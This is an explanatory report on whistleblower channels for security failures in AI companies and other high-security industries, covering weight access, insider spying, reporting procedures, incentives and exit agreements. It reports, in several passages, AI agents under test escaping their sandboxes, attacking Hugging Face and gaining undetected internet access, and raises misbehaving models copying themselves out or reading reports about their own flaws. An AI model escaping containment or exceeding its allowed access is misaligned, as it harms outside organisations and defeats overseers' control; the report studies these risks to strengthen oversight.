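# Whistleblower channels for reporting security failures in AI companies and other high-security industries

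## What a reporting channel is and what counts as a security failure

A reporting channel is a way for people who work in or with an organisation to warn about something wrong there. Unlike an informal complaint, it has a named recipient, rules for what the recipient does with a report, and some protection for the person who makes it. People who use these channels are usually called whistleblowers, though many employers prefer milder phrases such as "raising a concern". The nuclear power, aviation and defence industries have run such channels for decades, but AI companies are newer to them.

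This report covers warnings about security failures, which are weaknesses or lapses that let people or AI agents reach, take, alter or attack things they should not. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by running programs and opening files, as well as answering questions. A security failure can exist before anything goes wrong, so an unlocked door counts as one even if nobody has walked through it.

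### Three examples from AI companies

**Weights that too many staff can copy.** Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers called the model weights, and whoever copies them has the model. RAND, an American research organisation, called them the "crown jewels" of an AI company in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). A thief can also retrain the model to drop its safeguards, as Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Suppose 400 employees can download the weights but only 30 need to. An outsider could hijack any of the other 370 accounts, or an insider could abuse one. RAND advised cutting the number of people with access, and Delaney and colleagues want developers to tell regulators roughly how many people have each level of access.

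A similar concern arose at OpenAI about code rather than weights. Five people familiar with the company told Reuters that it stored most of its code in one place, where anyone with access to the code could read the details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it holds the weights and much of its most sensitive work elsewhere, according to NDTV's version of the story, *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*.

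**An insider who spies.** On 30 September 2026 OpenAI employees found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The company called the FBI, which arrested an OpenAI engineer in October, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. Prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept conversations. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. A recorder can still do damage, because some of the ideas behind a model fit into a brief conversation or a few lines of code. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* makes this point in arguing that computer defences alone are not enough.

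Colleagues can sometimes see part of a trade secret theft without recognizing it. ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* reports that US prosecutors accused the Google engineer Linwei Ding of having a colleague scan his access badge on three occasions so that he would seem to be in the building. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026. A badge that works for someone other than its owner is a security failure, and anyone at the door who noticed it could report it, whether or not a theft was taking place.

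**A test environment open to the internet.** Developers try out agents in a sandbox, a walled-off computing environment where mistakes should hurt nobody. If the sandbox has an open route to the internet, an agent under test can reach other people's computers and attack them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents under test hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including sandboxes, and that employees often modified those tools without always testing the changes for security problems. OpenAI said that it now conducts regular reviews. The NDTV story does not link the attack to any particular untested change, but such a change is worth reporting the day an engineer notices it.

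### Where security meets safety

AI safety here concerns the harm a system does through its own behaviour, such as giving a customer instructions for making a weapon. Security concerns who or what can access the system, and what the system can access. A rough test for a security failure is whether someone or something crossed a boundary that should have held. A thief who copies a model's weights has crossed one, while the customer who received weapon instructions has not. A security failure can also become a safety problem, for instance if the thief then removes the model's safeguards.

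An AI agent that escapes is both a safety failure and a security failure. Delaney and colleagues analyse misbehaving AI separately from malicious staff, but they list the same harms for each, including an unauthorised copy of the weights. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, groups the two together. As quoted by Delaney and colleagues, it requires signatories to protect against insider threats, including models that copy themselves out of the developer's systems.

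Where a law draws this line can decide whether it covers a given employee. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which six senators introduced in the US Congress and which was still a bill in July 2026, defines an "AI security vulnerability" as a lapse that could let a person acquire advanced AI technology "by theft or other means". Weights that too many staff can copy fit this definition easily, but the leaky sandbox fits badly, because an agent that gets out and attacks another company has not put the technology into anybody's hands. An engineer who reported the sandbox would probably have to rely on the bill's other category, which covers breaches of federal law and any "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger, and so might need to point to a bad response as well as a danger. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports people who report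 from inside AI companies, wants Congress to delete "failure to appropriately respond" because the phrase is undefined (*AWPA Suggested Amendments*, 2026).

### The steps of a channel

An employee notices a failure and decides whether to report it. If they do, the recipient sorts the report, investigates, gets someone to order a fix, and replies to the employee. *Whistleblowing management systems* (2021), a voluntary standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers the recipient's steps under four headings: receiving, assessing, addressing and concluding.

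An invented case shows what each step involves. An engineer notices that a contractor's account can download the weights of an unreleased model. She wonders whether this is intentional, whether a colleague has already reported it, and how the manager who granted the access will react. She decides to write to the company's hotline. The person who reads her message judges how likely and how serious the harm is and who should handle the report, a step ISO calls triage. This report goes to the front of the queue because the weights may still be exposed, and it should not go to the manager who granted the access. An investigator checks the access logs to establish whether the account can download the weights, who gave it that access, and whether anyone has used it. Someone with authority over the system, often not the investigator, closes the account. Hotline staff then tell the engineer what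 happened.

That last step looks like a courtesy and is easy to skip. But an engineer who hears nothing cannot tell a repaired fault from an ignored one, and next time she may go to a newspaper or keep quiet. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, recommend fixed deadlines for this reason and cite the EU's whistleblowing directive, which requires an acknowledgement within seven days and substantive feedback within three months. (Those are deadlines for replying to the reporter. An open path to the weights needs closing in hours.)

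A report can also reach the right people and still leave the reporter unsatisfied. The five people who spoke to Reuters said that OpenAI employees took security concerns to top leaders and the board, and that some came away believing management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security and has responded decisively to the risks it found. Outsiders cannot easily judge which account is fairer because they cannot inspect the controls in dispute.

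### Who receives a report and who is protected

An internal report goes to someone inside the employer, such as a manager, a hotline or the board. An external report goes to a legislator, the press, or a labour, security or regulatory body. Internal reports are faster, since the recipient may be able to fix the problem the same day. They work badly when the recipient caused the failure or failed to act on an earlier warning about it. Lawmakers can choose which routes to cover. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) mentions company boards and a designated government body as possible recipients. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover reports to supervisors, colleagues with the power to investigate or act, regulators, law enforcement and members of Congress, but it does not list journalists.

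Reports also differ in who knows the reporter's name. Nobody knows it when a report is anonymous, while the recipient of a confidential report knows it and keeps it secret. The ISO guidelines allow exceptions to confidentiality for people who need to know and for disclosures that the law requires. Anonymity protects the reporter more, but the investigator may have no way to ask a follow-up question. In security work, it may also protect the reporter less than it seems to. If six people can open the store of model weights, an anonymous report about it has six possible authors. Restricting access is good security practice, but a company that cuts access from 400 people to 30 also makes its remaining staff easier to identify.

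A protected disclosure is a report that the law forbids the employer to punish. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes the standard case as an employee who notices that the employer is breaking the law and tells the authorities. Protection is less certain when the danger involves no violation of the law, the person reporting it is a contractor, or the report goes to a journalist instead of an official, and laws differ in how they treat these cases.

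Most such laws require the reporter to have a reasonable belief, even if it turns out to be wrong. Ganz and Koch explain this as what a reasonable person of similar expertise would have believed in the same circumstances. Suppose an engineer sees a huge transfer of data leaving the company at three in the morning for an address she does not know, and reports a theft, but the transfer turns out to be a backup. Her report still qualifies if a competent colleague looking at the same logs would also have suspected theft. A hunch based on a co-worker's nationality would not qualify.

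Retaliation is harm done to someone because they reported. Dismissal and demotion are the obvious forms, and ISO adds less obvious ones, such as a poor performance rating, isolation, or revealing the reporter's name. ISO does not count action taken over the reporter's own misconduct if it is unrelated to the report. That exception could matter a good deal in security cases. An engineer who proves that anyone can copy the weights by copying them herself has probably broken a rule, and her employer can claim to be punishing the copying. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would also protect only a "lawful act", so it is safer to report a weakness without exploiting it.

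### Why counting reports does not count failures

It is tempting to judge a company's security by the number of reports its hotline receives. The trouble is that the number depends on three things at once:

reports = failures × share noticed × share reported

Here "share reported" means the share of noticed failures that somebody reports. Suppose one company has 100 failures, and staff notice half of them and report a fifth of those. Its hotline receives 100 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 10 reports. A second company has 20 failures, and staff again notice half but report every one they notice, so its hotline also receives 20 × 0.5 × 1 = 10 reports. Both hotlines receive the same number of reports, but 90 failures remain unreported at the first company and 10 at the second.

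Changes in the number of reports can also mislead. If the first company wins its employees' trust and they begin to report two-fifths of the failures they notice, its reports double to 20 while its failures stay at 100. A board that took this rise as a sign of worsening security would be wrong. A fall in reports is also ambiguous, since it may mean that there are fewer failures or that more employees have given up on reporting them.

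Estimating the number of failures from the number of reports requires an estimate of the two shares. One way to get this is to plant harmless faults. If the first company plants 50, such as dummy accounts with far too much access, and staff report 5, the product of the two shares is about a tenth, so ten genuine reports suggest roughly 100 genuine failures. This works only if staff spot and report planted faults at the same rate as real ones, which is a big assumption. Real logs also contain duplicates and mistakes, so the result is a rough estimate at best.

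### Evidence that can help an attacker

A report of a security failure can help an attacker if the wrong person reads it, unlike a report about a worn engine part. If it explains how to reach a model's weights from a contractor's laptop, for example, an attacker can use that route until someone closes it. Delaney and colleagues write that details of a company's defences against its own staff can serve as "a roadmap for malicious insiders", so they want companies to send those details to regulators in a confidential annex.

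A reporting channel's inbox may be full of unrepaired security failures, which makes it worth stealing, so it needs better protection than an ordinary complaints box. If a report concerns a suspected spy, the person who receives it may be that spy or a colleague. At an AI company, a misbehaving AI system might also get access to what people have written about it, a risk Delaney and colleagues raise in their advice on redacting risk reports. For example, an agent that can search the company's messages could find a report about a flaw in its own sandbox.

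An employer can also invoke secrecy to stop embarrassing reports from reaching outsiders. But LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about advanced models would let a company obtain a rival's weights by hiring someone with access to them, and that protecting public disclosure too broadly could help hostile states copy dangerous capabilities. It suggests a government office that can receive such reports securely, ideally one already used to handling sensitive information about AI security. When the evidence is classified, as it often is in defence, the law also governs whom a whistleblower may tell.

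## Why employees see security failures before outsiders do

Employees have a head start in noticing security failures because they come across them while doing their jobs, whereas auditors, regulators and outside researchers have to go looking. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) describes the same gap in fraud detection as a difference in cost. Staff learn the relevant facts through their normal work, often at no cost, while a lawyer or securities regulator has to search for them in a mass of irrelevant information.

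### What the people inside can see

Much of what employees know is never written down. Suppose a team finds the approved way of moving files too slow and starts using somebody's personal cloud account. The written policy forbids this, so an auditor who reads the policy and interviews the security manager finds nothing wrong, but everyone on the team knows about the account.

An auditor can ask for an access list but may have trouble interpreting it. A list of 400 people who can open the store of model weights looks much the same whether all of them need access or most of them changed teams last year. The list also would not show that three engineers share a password.

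Changes to internal tools are harder to catch because they happen quickly. An engineer might loosen a sandbox's restrictions on Tuesday to run a test, intending to restore them on Friday. If nobody reviews the change, only the engineer and perhaps a nearby colleague know about it. An inspector who visits once a year sees only how the tool is set up that day.

Companies sometimes put off security work to meet a launch date. An outside researcher may find the resulting flaw, but she cannot tell whether the company missed it or knew about it and shipped the product anyway. Better testing can catch flaws that a company missed, but if the company chose to leave one open, somebody needs to overrule that choice.

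Outsiders have their own advantages, because they can attack a system as a thief would and do not answer to a manager who wants the launch to go ahead. In 2026 independent researchers found bugs that let them view OpenAI employees' internal communications, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. Employees can also get used to a failure. Someone who has propped open the same door every morning for two years may no longer think of it as a problem. So employees are most likely to be the first to notice failures in how a company works, and less likely to be the first to find flaws in software that anyone can buy and take apart.

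### The warnings at OpenAI

Most of the public record on OpenAI comes from the New York Times story of 29 September 2026 and the Reuters story of November 2026. Both rely heavily on unnamed sources, though the Times reporters also viewed some of the messages.

Five people told Reuters, in a story carried by NDTV, that some OpenAI staff were raising concerns before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. The staff argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information about the company's technology fairly easily. These earliest warnings are hard to disprove because they were so broad that almost any later break-in would seem to confirm them.

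In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", about his fear that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. The same year an intruder broke into the company's systems and stole details of GPT-4, one of its models, and Aschenbrenner then passed the memo to some members of the board. Reuters attributes its account of the memo to three people familiar with the matter. OpenAI says the hacker reached only company-wide channels on Slack, a workplace messaging service. This makes the break-in sound less serious, but it also partly supports Aschenbrenner's concern, because it implies that every employee could read details of GPT-4. Reuters does not link the hacker to China, so the break-in is evidence that OpenAI protected its secrets loosely, but not that China was spying on it.

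Staff also complained about how much one person's access to the shared code repository exposes. Its dense, complicated code may once have put thieves off, but AI agents can now sift through that much material. In July 2026 researchers at Hacktron AI, a security firm, showed that the worry was realistic. They say they used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and gained access to some internal systems, including the repository. The researchers were friendly and told OpenAI what they had done. Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, at first wrote that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths, according to messages seen by The New York Times. He later apologised, and OpenAI thanked them, paid them $6,500 and said it had taken steps to make similar attacks less likely.

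The unreviewed sandboxes, which OpenAI says it now checks regularly, are a weaker example of a warning. Reuters does not report that any of its three sources raised the problem with management before the summer of 2026. The sources also described a different danger, that untested changes might let outsiders attack the sandboxes, whereas the trouble that summer came from agents inside them.

Two employees came closer to predicting that trouble. Months beforehand, they warned top executives by email that nobody was properly monitoring OpenAI's newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to go ahead as fast as possible to release the models on time. Times reporters viewed messages, which are firm evidence that the employees gave the warning, but the claim that no new security measures followed rests on the employees' word. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, told the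 paper that the company takes all security concerns seriously and has internal channels for safety issues. He said it had slowed some development and was strengthening security in research and testing.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations. The emails had been about monitoring, while the break-out was a failure of containment. Better monitoring might have caught the agents sooner, but neither news story shows whether it would have. Evidence that came out in September supports the two employees more directly. A retrospective review found cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had detected at the time, as one would expect if monitoring was poor.

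The recording device that OpenAI staff found on 30 September 2026 matches the earlier warnings least closely. Several former employees said afterwards that it did not surprise them, but neither news story mentions an earlier warning about bugged rooms. The details come from a criminal complaint that no court has yet tested. Prosecutors allege that the engineer planted the device about two days before staff found it, in a room where he had no authority to attend meetings, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Cameras elsewhere in the office showed him near the room nearly a dozen times that month. CBS News reported that he also allegedly used a company productivity tool to look up meeting rooms and calendars.

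An outside auditor would have had almost no chance of noticing the listening device in OpenAI's conference room, while someone on the same floor might have. According to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), OpenAI says it used its own models to trace where the device came from and who had planted it. The company cites its recent actions as a sign that its security programme works. That is fair, since many hidden microphones probably go undetected for more than two days. But its response to a spy is little evidence of how it responds to an employee who complains that too many people can read the code.

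### A login flaw at Microsoft

In a case from outside AI, an employee's warning matched what later happened much more closely. Andrew Harris worked at Microsoft on a team that responded to break-ins at the company's most sensitive customers. While investigating one in 2016, he began to suspect a Microsoft program that lets people log in once to use nearly everything they need, both on their employer's servers and in the cloud. The program identifies each user with a digital pass, which it signs with a secret key. Harris found that an intruder who got onto the employer's server and copied the key could forge passes for anybody, including users with the highest level of access. The cloud service would then treat the intruder as a legitimate user, and little in the logs would look unusual.

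ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, reported that Harris took the flaw to the Microsoft Security Response Center, the team that decides which reported weaknesses need fixing. The centre declined to act, arguing that an attacker would first have to break into the customer's own server, and that this server was the security boundary that mattered. Harris then suggested that the managers of the login product tell customers to switch off the single login as a stopgap. By his account, everyone agreed that the problem was huge, but nobody wanted to fix it quickly. A public warning might tip off attackers. Switching off the single login would also stop federal employees from using their smart cards to reach the cloud, while Microsoft was hoping to win a very large government contract.

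CyberArk, an outside security firm, published the same flaw in 2017 with a demonstration of how to exploit it, and researchers from another firm, Mandiant, presented an attack of this kind at a conference in March 2019. Harris found the flaw before CyberArk did, but probably by months rather than years. Neither firm could see that Microsoft had already considered a stopgap and rejected it, partly for business reasons. Harris told ProPublica that the company had nothing like an inspector general (an internal investigator with some independence from management), so he had nowhere else to take the problem.

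Harris left Microsoft in August 2020. Four months later, news broke of the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian state hackers used the flaw, among other methods, to steal data from US government agencies. Microsoft then advised customers to switch off the single login, as he had proposed three years earlier.

Most of this is Harris's own account, and he now works for a competitor of Microsoft. But three former colleagues remember him complaining about the decision at the time, and a New York Police Department official confirmed that Harris had warned him about the weakness in person. Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings, but said its assessment had gone through several reviews and matched the industry consensus. CyberArk partly supports this, saying other security researchers were also dismissive of the flaw. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the Senate that the hackers had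 used the flaw in only 15% of the 60 cases identified by then, or nine cases, though he acknowledged that there were certainly more victims.

### Who brings corporate fraud to light

A few cases cannot show how often employees expose problems, but a study by Dyck and colleagues, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010, tried to measure this for corporate fraud. They started with 2,171 lawsuits that shareholders filed in the United States between 1996 and 2004. They kept suits against American companies with at least $750 million in assets and removed those that looked frivolous, for instance because a court had dismissed them or the company had settled for less than $3 million. This left 216 cases. Almost all ended in a settlement with no admission of guilt, so they remain alleged frauds.

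For each case, the researchers collected about 800 news articles and identified who had first set events in motion. This test is strict enough to exclude Sherron Watkins, the best-known whistleblower at the energy company Enron, because a regional edition of the *Wall Street Journal* had raised the alarm before her.

In about 30% of the cases the company's own governance brought the fraud out, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. That left 152 cases, and these are the ones the researchers compared:

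| Who revealed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) | 14.5% |
| Media | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator | 7% |

Employees exposed more of these frauds than any other group, but they accounted for only about 26 cases, less than a fifth of the total. Their true share may be somewhat higher, since an employee might have secretly tipped off a journalist or regulator.

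The study also found that access to inside information raised by 15 percentage points the chance that a given kind of person would reveal a fraud. But the effect disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to bigger frauds. Their explanation is that the effort of finding things out deters people only when the stakes are small. If security works the same way, outsiders will look hardest for the biggest failures, and employees will have less of a head start in finding those.

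Rewards made a large difference too. In health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can claim a share of the money it recovers, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care employees presumably do not see three times as much fraud as other employees, so most of this gap probably comes from a greater willingness to speak. The figures record who spoke first, which is only a rough guide to who noticed the fraud first, because they leave out employees who noticed it early and said nothing.

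The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys its members every two years. For *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), it asked them to describe the largest case they had investigated since January 2024 in which someone defrauded their own employer. The investigation had to be complete and the culprit reasonably certain. Of 10,276 responses, 2,402 were usable. Tips uncovered 43% of these frauds, nearly three times the share for the next most common method, according to Mondaq's *ACFE 2026 Report*. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. Multiplying 43% by 55% suggests that employee tips uncovered about 24% of the frauds. However, the sample is not random, because members picked their largest cases and unsolved frauds were excluded.

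These percentages apply only partly to security. A fraudster hides what he is doing, whereas a whole team may know that an access list is out of date, so employees probably notice a larger share of security failures than of frauds. Customers and vendors can help catch fraud because they often see the invoices or lose the money, but customers wouldn't notice that somebody had copied model weights, because the originals stay in place. On the other hand, many outside researchers look for security flaws, sometimes for a reward, and companies run software that constantly checks for intruders. Neither 17% nor 24% is therefore a sound estimate for AI companies. The studies also cover only frauds that had already begun when somebody revealed them, whereas a security warning is most useful before anyone has exploited the weakness, when it is also hardest to prove right.

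### How often a warning is right

We know about Harris and the OpenAI emails because something went wrong afterwards, which gave reporters a reason to look for people who had seen it coming and gave those people a reason to talk. Warnings about break-ins that never happen don't usually make the news. Hindsight bias also makes a warning look clearer than it did at the time. Former employees told ProPublica that Microsoft's response centre received hundreds or even thousands of reports a month, and nobody there could have known that Russian hackers would use the flaw Harris reported and not one of the others.

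A hypothetical example shows how misleading this can be. A company's staff give 200 warnings over two years, each about a different weakness, and 120 of the weaknesses are real. Attackers exploit three of those 120, and they also get in seven times by routes that nobody had warned about.

| | Attack followed | No attack followed |
|---|---|---|
| Staff warned | 3 | 197 |
| Nobody warned | 7 | unknown |

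Only 1.5% of the warnings came before an attack, and only three of the ten attacks had a warning, although 60% of the warnings described a weakness that existed. A reporter who finds the three cases in the top left can still truthfully write that the company had warnings before it was attacked.

Someone deciding whether to investigate a report should care mainly about the 60%, but even the 1.5% can justify a repair. If each fix costs $10,000 and works, fixing all 200 costs $2 million and prevents three attacks, so the repairs pay off if an attack would cost more than about $670,000. The theft of a leading model's weights would probably cost far more.

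The table also puts the most useful warnings in the same box as false alarms, because no attack follows when a company fixes a weakness. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns its researchers had raised, The New York Times reported. If those researchers were right, the public may never see an incident that proves it. The decision also suggests that OpenAI's management does not always ignore its staff, though it came after the attack on Hugging Face.

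To find out how often warnings are right, a company would need to log each one on the day it arrived, along with the system it concerned and what the employee expected to go wrong. Testers would then try to break into a random sample of those systems, as they were before any repairs, and into similar systems that had drawn no complaints, without knowing which were which. If the testers succeeded equally often with both groups, staff warnings would be a poor guide to where the weaknesses are. Investigators would also have to check whether the log contained a warning about each known incident.

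Microsoft could try a simpler version with its old records by counting how many of the reported flaws its response centre declined to act on in 2017 were later exploited by attackers. AI companies have shorter histories and fewer serious incidents, so several would have to pool their logs to get meaningful numbers.

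## What decides whether an employee speaks up

An employee who notices a security failure still has to decide whether to report it. One simple way to model the decision is to compare what she expects to gain with what she expects to lose. She reports if:

(chance of a fix × value of the fix) + expected reward > (chance of retaliation × cost of retaliation) + effort

The value of the fix here means how much she would personally give up to see the failure repaired, which may be far less than the fix is worth to the company or the public. The chance of a fix should include only the increase that her own report brings. If a colleague is going to report the same failure anyway, her report adds little, which may be why a failure that a whole team knows about can go unreported for months.

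### An engineer with unvested shares

AI companies often pay staff partly in shares that vest, or become the employee's own, in stages over several years. An employee who loses her job usually loses any shares that have not vested.

Suppose the engineer who found the contractor's account with access to unreleased weights has $1.2 million in unvested shares. She would pay $100,000 to have the account closed, and she thinks a report has a 30% chance of achieving that. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the company would push her out, and she values the effort of reporting at $2,000. Reporting has an expected benefit to her of $30,000 and an expected cost of $62,000, so she keeps quiet, even though she thinks retaliation is unlikely.

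| | Fix | Reward | Retaliation | Effort | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named report, no reward | 30% × $100,000 = $30,000 | $0 | 5% × $1.2m = $60,000 | $2,000 | −$32,000 |
| Anonymous report | 20% × $100,000 = $20,000 | $0 | 1% × $1.2m = $12,000 | $2,000 | +$6,000 |
| 1% chance of a $5m reward | $30,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 | $2,000 | +$18,000 |
| Company known for fixing things | 70% × $100,000 = $70,000 | $0 | $60,000 | $2,000 | +$8,000 |

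Any one of the three changes is enough to make her speak up. Anonymity slightly reduces the chance of a fix but reduces the chance of retaliation much more, as long as many other people could have written the report. A record of fixing reported problems is enough even if she fears retaliation as much as before. That fear would probably fall too, because a manager who fixes what staff report has less reason to punish them for reporting it.

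Timing also matters. If half her shares vest in the spring, the cost of retaliation after that drops to $600,000, and the two sides nearly balance, at $30,000 against $32,000. This gives her a reason to delay reporting until spring, and the contractor's account stays open while she waits.

### Duty, loyalty and doubt

This comparison leaves out duty. Some people report because they think it is right, whether or not the problem gets fixed. We could represent duty as a sum of money on the left-hand side, but then we could explain any decision afterwards by choosing a suitable sum.

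Loyalty can discourage an employee from reporting or encourage it. The engineer may not want to embarrass the manager who granted the access, or to delay a launch her friends have worked on all year. But loyalty to the company could also lead her to report the problem, and to use the hotline instead of going to a newspaper. She may also doubt her own judgement, thinking that perhaps the contractor needs the access and she has misunderstood the project.

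Few people facing this choice calmly calculate the probabilities, so the comparison is a poor guide to what one engineer will do. It is more useful for guessing whether reports across a few thousand employees will rise or fall when a company changes its policies.

### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, examined what real whistleblowers considered when deciding whether to speak up. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American group that works with whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. For each case, they used interviews, news reports and some academic work to fill in 58 fields about the person, the employer, the wrongdoing and the motives. They left fields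 open where the evidence was unclear, so many of their results are ranges.

At least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers (87%) had some moral motive. Motives overlapped, with at least ten people also holding a grudge and money playing a part in eight cases. The 87% may be too high, since whistleblowers look better if they claim noble motives. The researchers tried to correct for this by comparing several people's accounts and by looking at what the whistleblower stood to gain. They also cite a study of 26 people who exposed wrongdoing at drug companies. The top three motives these people gave were integrity, justice and altruism, even though they had filed lawsuits that could pay them 15–25% of the money recovered.

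The deterrents bear more directly on the comparison above:

| What held the whistleblower back | Present | Absent | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social pressure | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Fear of retaliation | 13 | 5 | 12 |
| Doubt that anyone would act | 12 | 5 | 13 |
| Fear of legal consequences | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| Concern about the effect on the organisation | 2 | 25 | 3 |

Excluding the unclear cases, fear of retaliation was present in 72% of cases, doubt that anyone would act in 71%, and social pressure in 67%. There are too few cases to treat these percentages as different. Laws against retaliation address only the fear, and an employer that wants more reports may gain as much from showing staff that it acts on reports as from protecting them against retaliation.

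The fear was often justified. Between 17 and 20 of the whistleblowers (57–67%) suffered retaliation, including six to nine who unjustly lost their jobs and four who received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed 13 to 17 careers and helped five to nine. Only four whistleblowers (13%) sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it.

Half the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's data made their first report outside the organisation, and over 80% made their last one outside. Beri and Baker describe whistleblowing as a drawn-out process in which people move towards more independent recipients, and they note that an earlier study found the same pattern. But the way they chose their cases could produce much of the shift in their data. A list of notable whistleblowers omits people whose problem was fixed after one internal report, such as an engineer whose manager closes an open account the same afternoon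 she tells him about it.

The retaliation figure has the same problem, because a dismissal or a death threat helps make a case famous. The 57–67% figure therefore probably overstates the risk of retaliation for an ordinary internal report, perhaps by a lot. The low rate of anonymity is also suspect, as the researchers acknowledge, because a named hero makes a better story. The sample is also small. Even if it were a fair sample of all whistleblowers, 17 cases out of 30 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 39% and 73%.

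The most serious gap is that everyone in the sample spoke up successfully. The table therefore shows deterrents that people overcame, which may differ from those that keep others silent. Beri and Baker collected what they could about colleagues who kept quiet, but the information was too sparse and imprecise to publish. Staff who say nothing rarely leave a public record. An AI company could learn more from an anonymous survey asking its employees whether they had seen a security failure in the past year, whether they had reported it and, if not, why not.

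### Exit agreements and the "right to warn"

In early 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement that forbade them to criticise the company for life. They could lose their vested shares if they refused to sign or later broke the agreement. Vested shares should not affect whether an employee speaks up, because she already owns them, but these terms put them at risk. The news site Vox revealed the terms in May 2024. According to the part of the Vox report that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, even admitting that the agreement existed would have broken it.

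Signing was also risky. An online post, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, argues that anyone who signed took on unlimited liability for any financial or reputational harm they later caused the company. In principle, a former employee who wrote one critical blog post might have owed the company more than she could pay.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who joined OpenAI in 2022, resigned in 2024 and refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement. He put about $2 million in shares at risk to keep his "freedom to speak up", according to TIME. He later said he had lost confidence in OpenAI's ability to act responsibly as it developed more powerful AI, VentureBeat reported. He accepted a large and likely financial loss without a particular fix in mind, which is hard to explain without a sense of duty.

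OpenAI backed down within about a week of the Vox report. On 23 May 2024 it told former employees that it had not cancelled anyone's vested shares and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. CNBC saw the memo, and its story ran on NBC Los Angeles. The company also removed the clause from its standard exit papers. It released most former staff from their promise not to criticise it, though not those whose agreements were mutual, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) explains. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised and said he had not known about the clause. Documents leaked to Vox suggest otherwise, Gizmodo reported, because he and other executives had signed papers containing such terms. (A signature does not prove that he read them closely.)

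OpenAI says it never took back anyone's vested shares. Even if that is true, the threat alone can keep people quiet. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, think a court might refuse to enforce such an agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but the prospect of a lawsuit could still deter her. They add that OpenAI's promise did not change the law, so any other AI company could offer its staff the same terms.

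Shares that cannot be sold can also discourage people who left on good terms from speaking up. Ho, a former OpenAI researcher, had $700,000 of vested equity that he could not sell and thought overvalued, according to Fortune's *‘I’m just stuck’* (2026). He called it a "huge proportion" of his net worth. Nothing suggests that Ho knows of a security failure, but someone in his position who did would have a financial reason to keep it out of the press.

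Twelve days after OpenAI's memo, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be at fault. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much, they wrote, because those laws focus on illegal activity and many of the risks were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

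- not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested shares
- to set up a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to let staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, provided they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

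OpenAI's changes in May had dealt with much of the first request. The last request is the hardest to apply to security, because publishing the details of a failure can help an attacker. The letter partly addresses this problem, since the signatories agreed to avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and, once an adequate anonymous process existed, to use it first.

The signatures fit the comparison quite well, though the numbers are tiny. Four of the five people who still worked at an AI company, and so had jobs to lose, signed anonymously, compared with two of the eight who had left. All four worked at OpenAI.

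### Disputed dismissals at OpenAI

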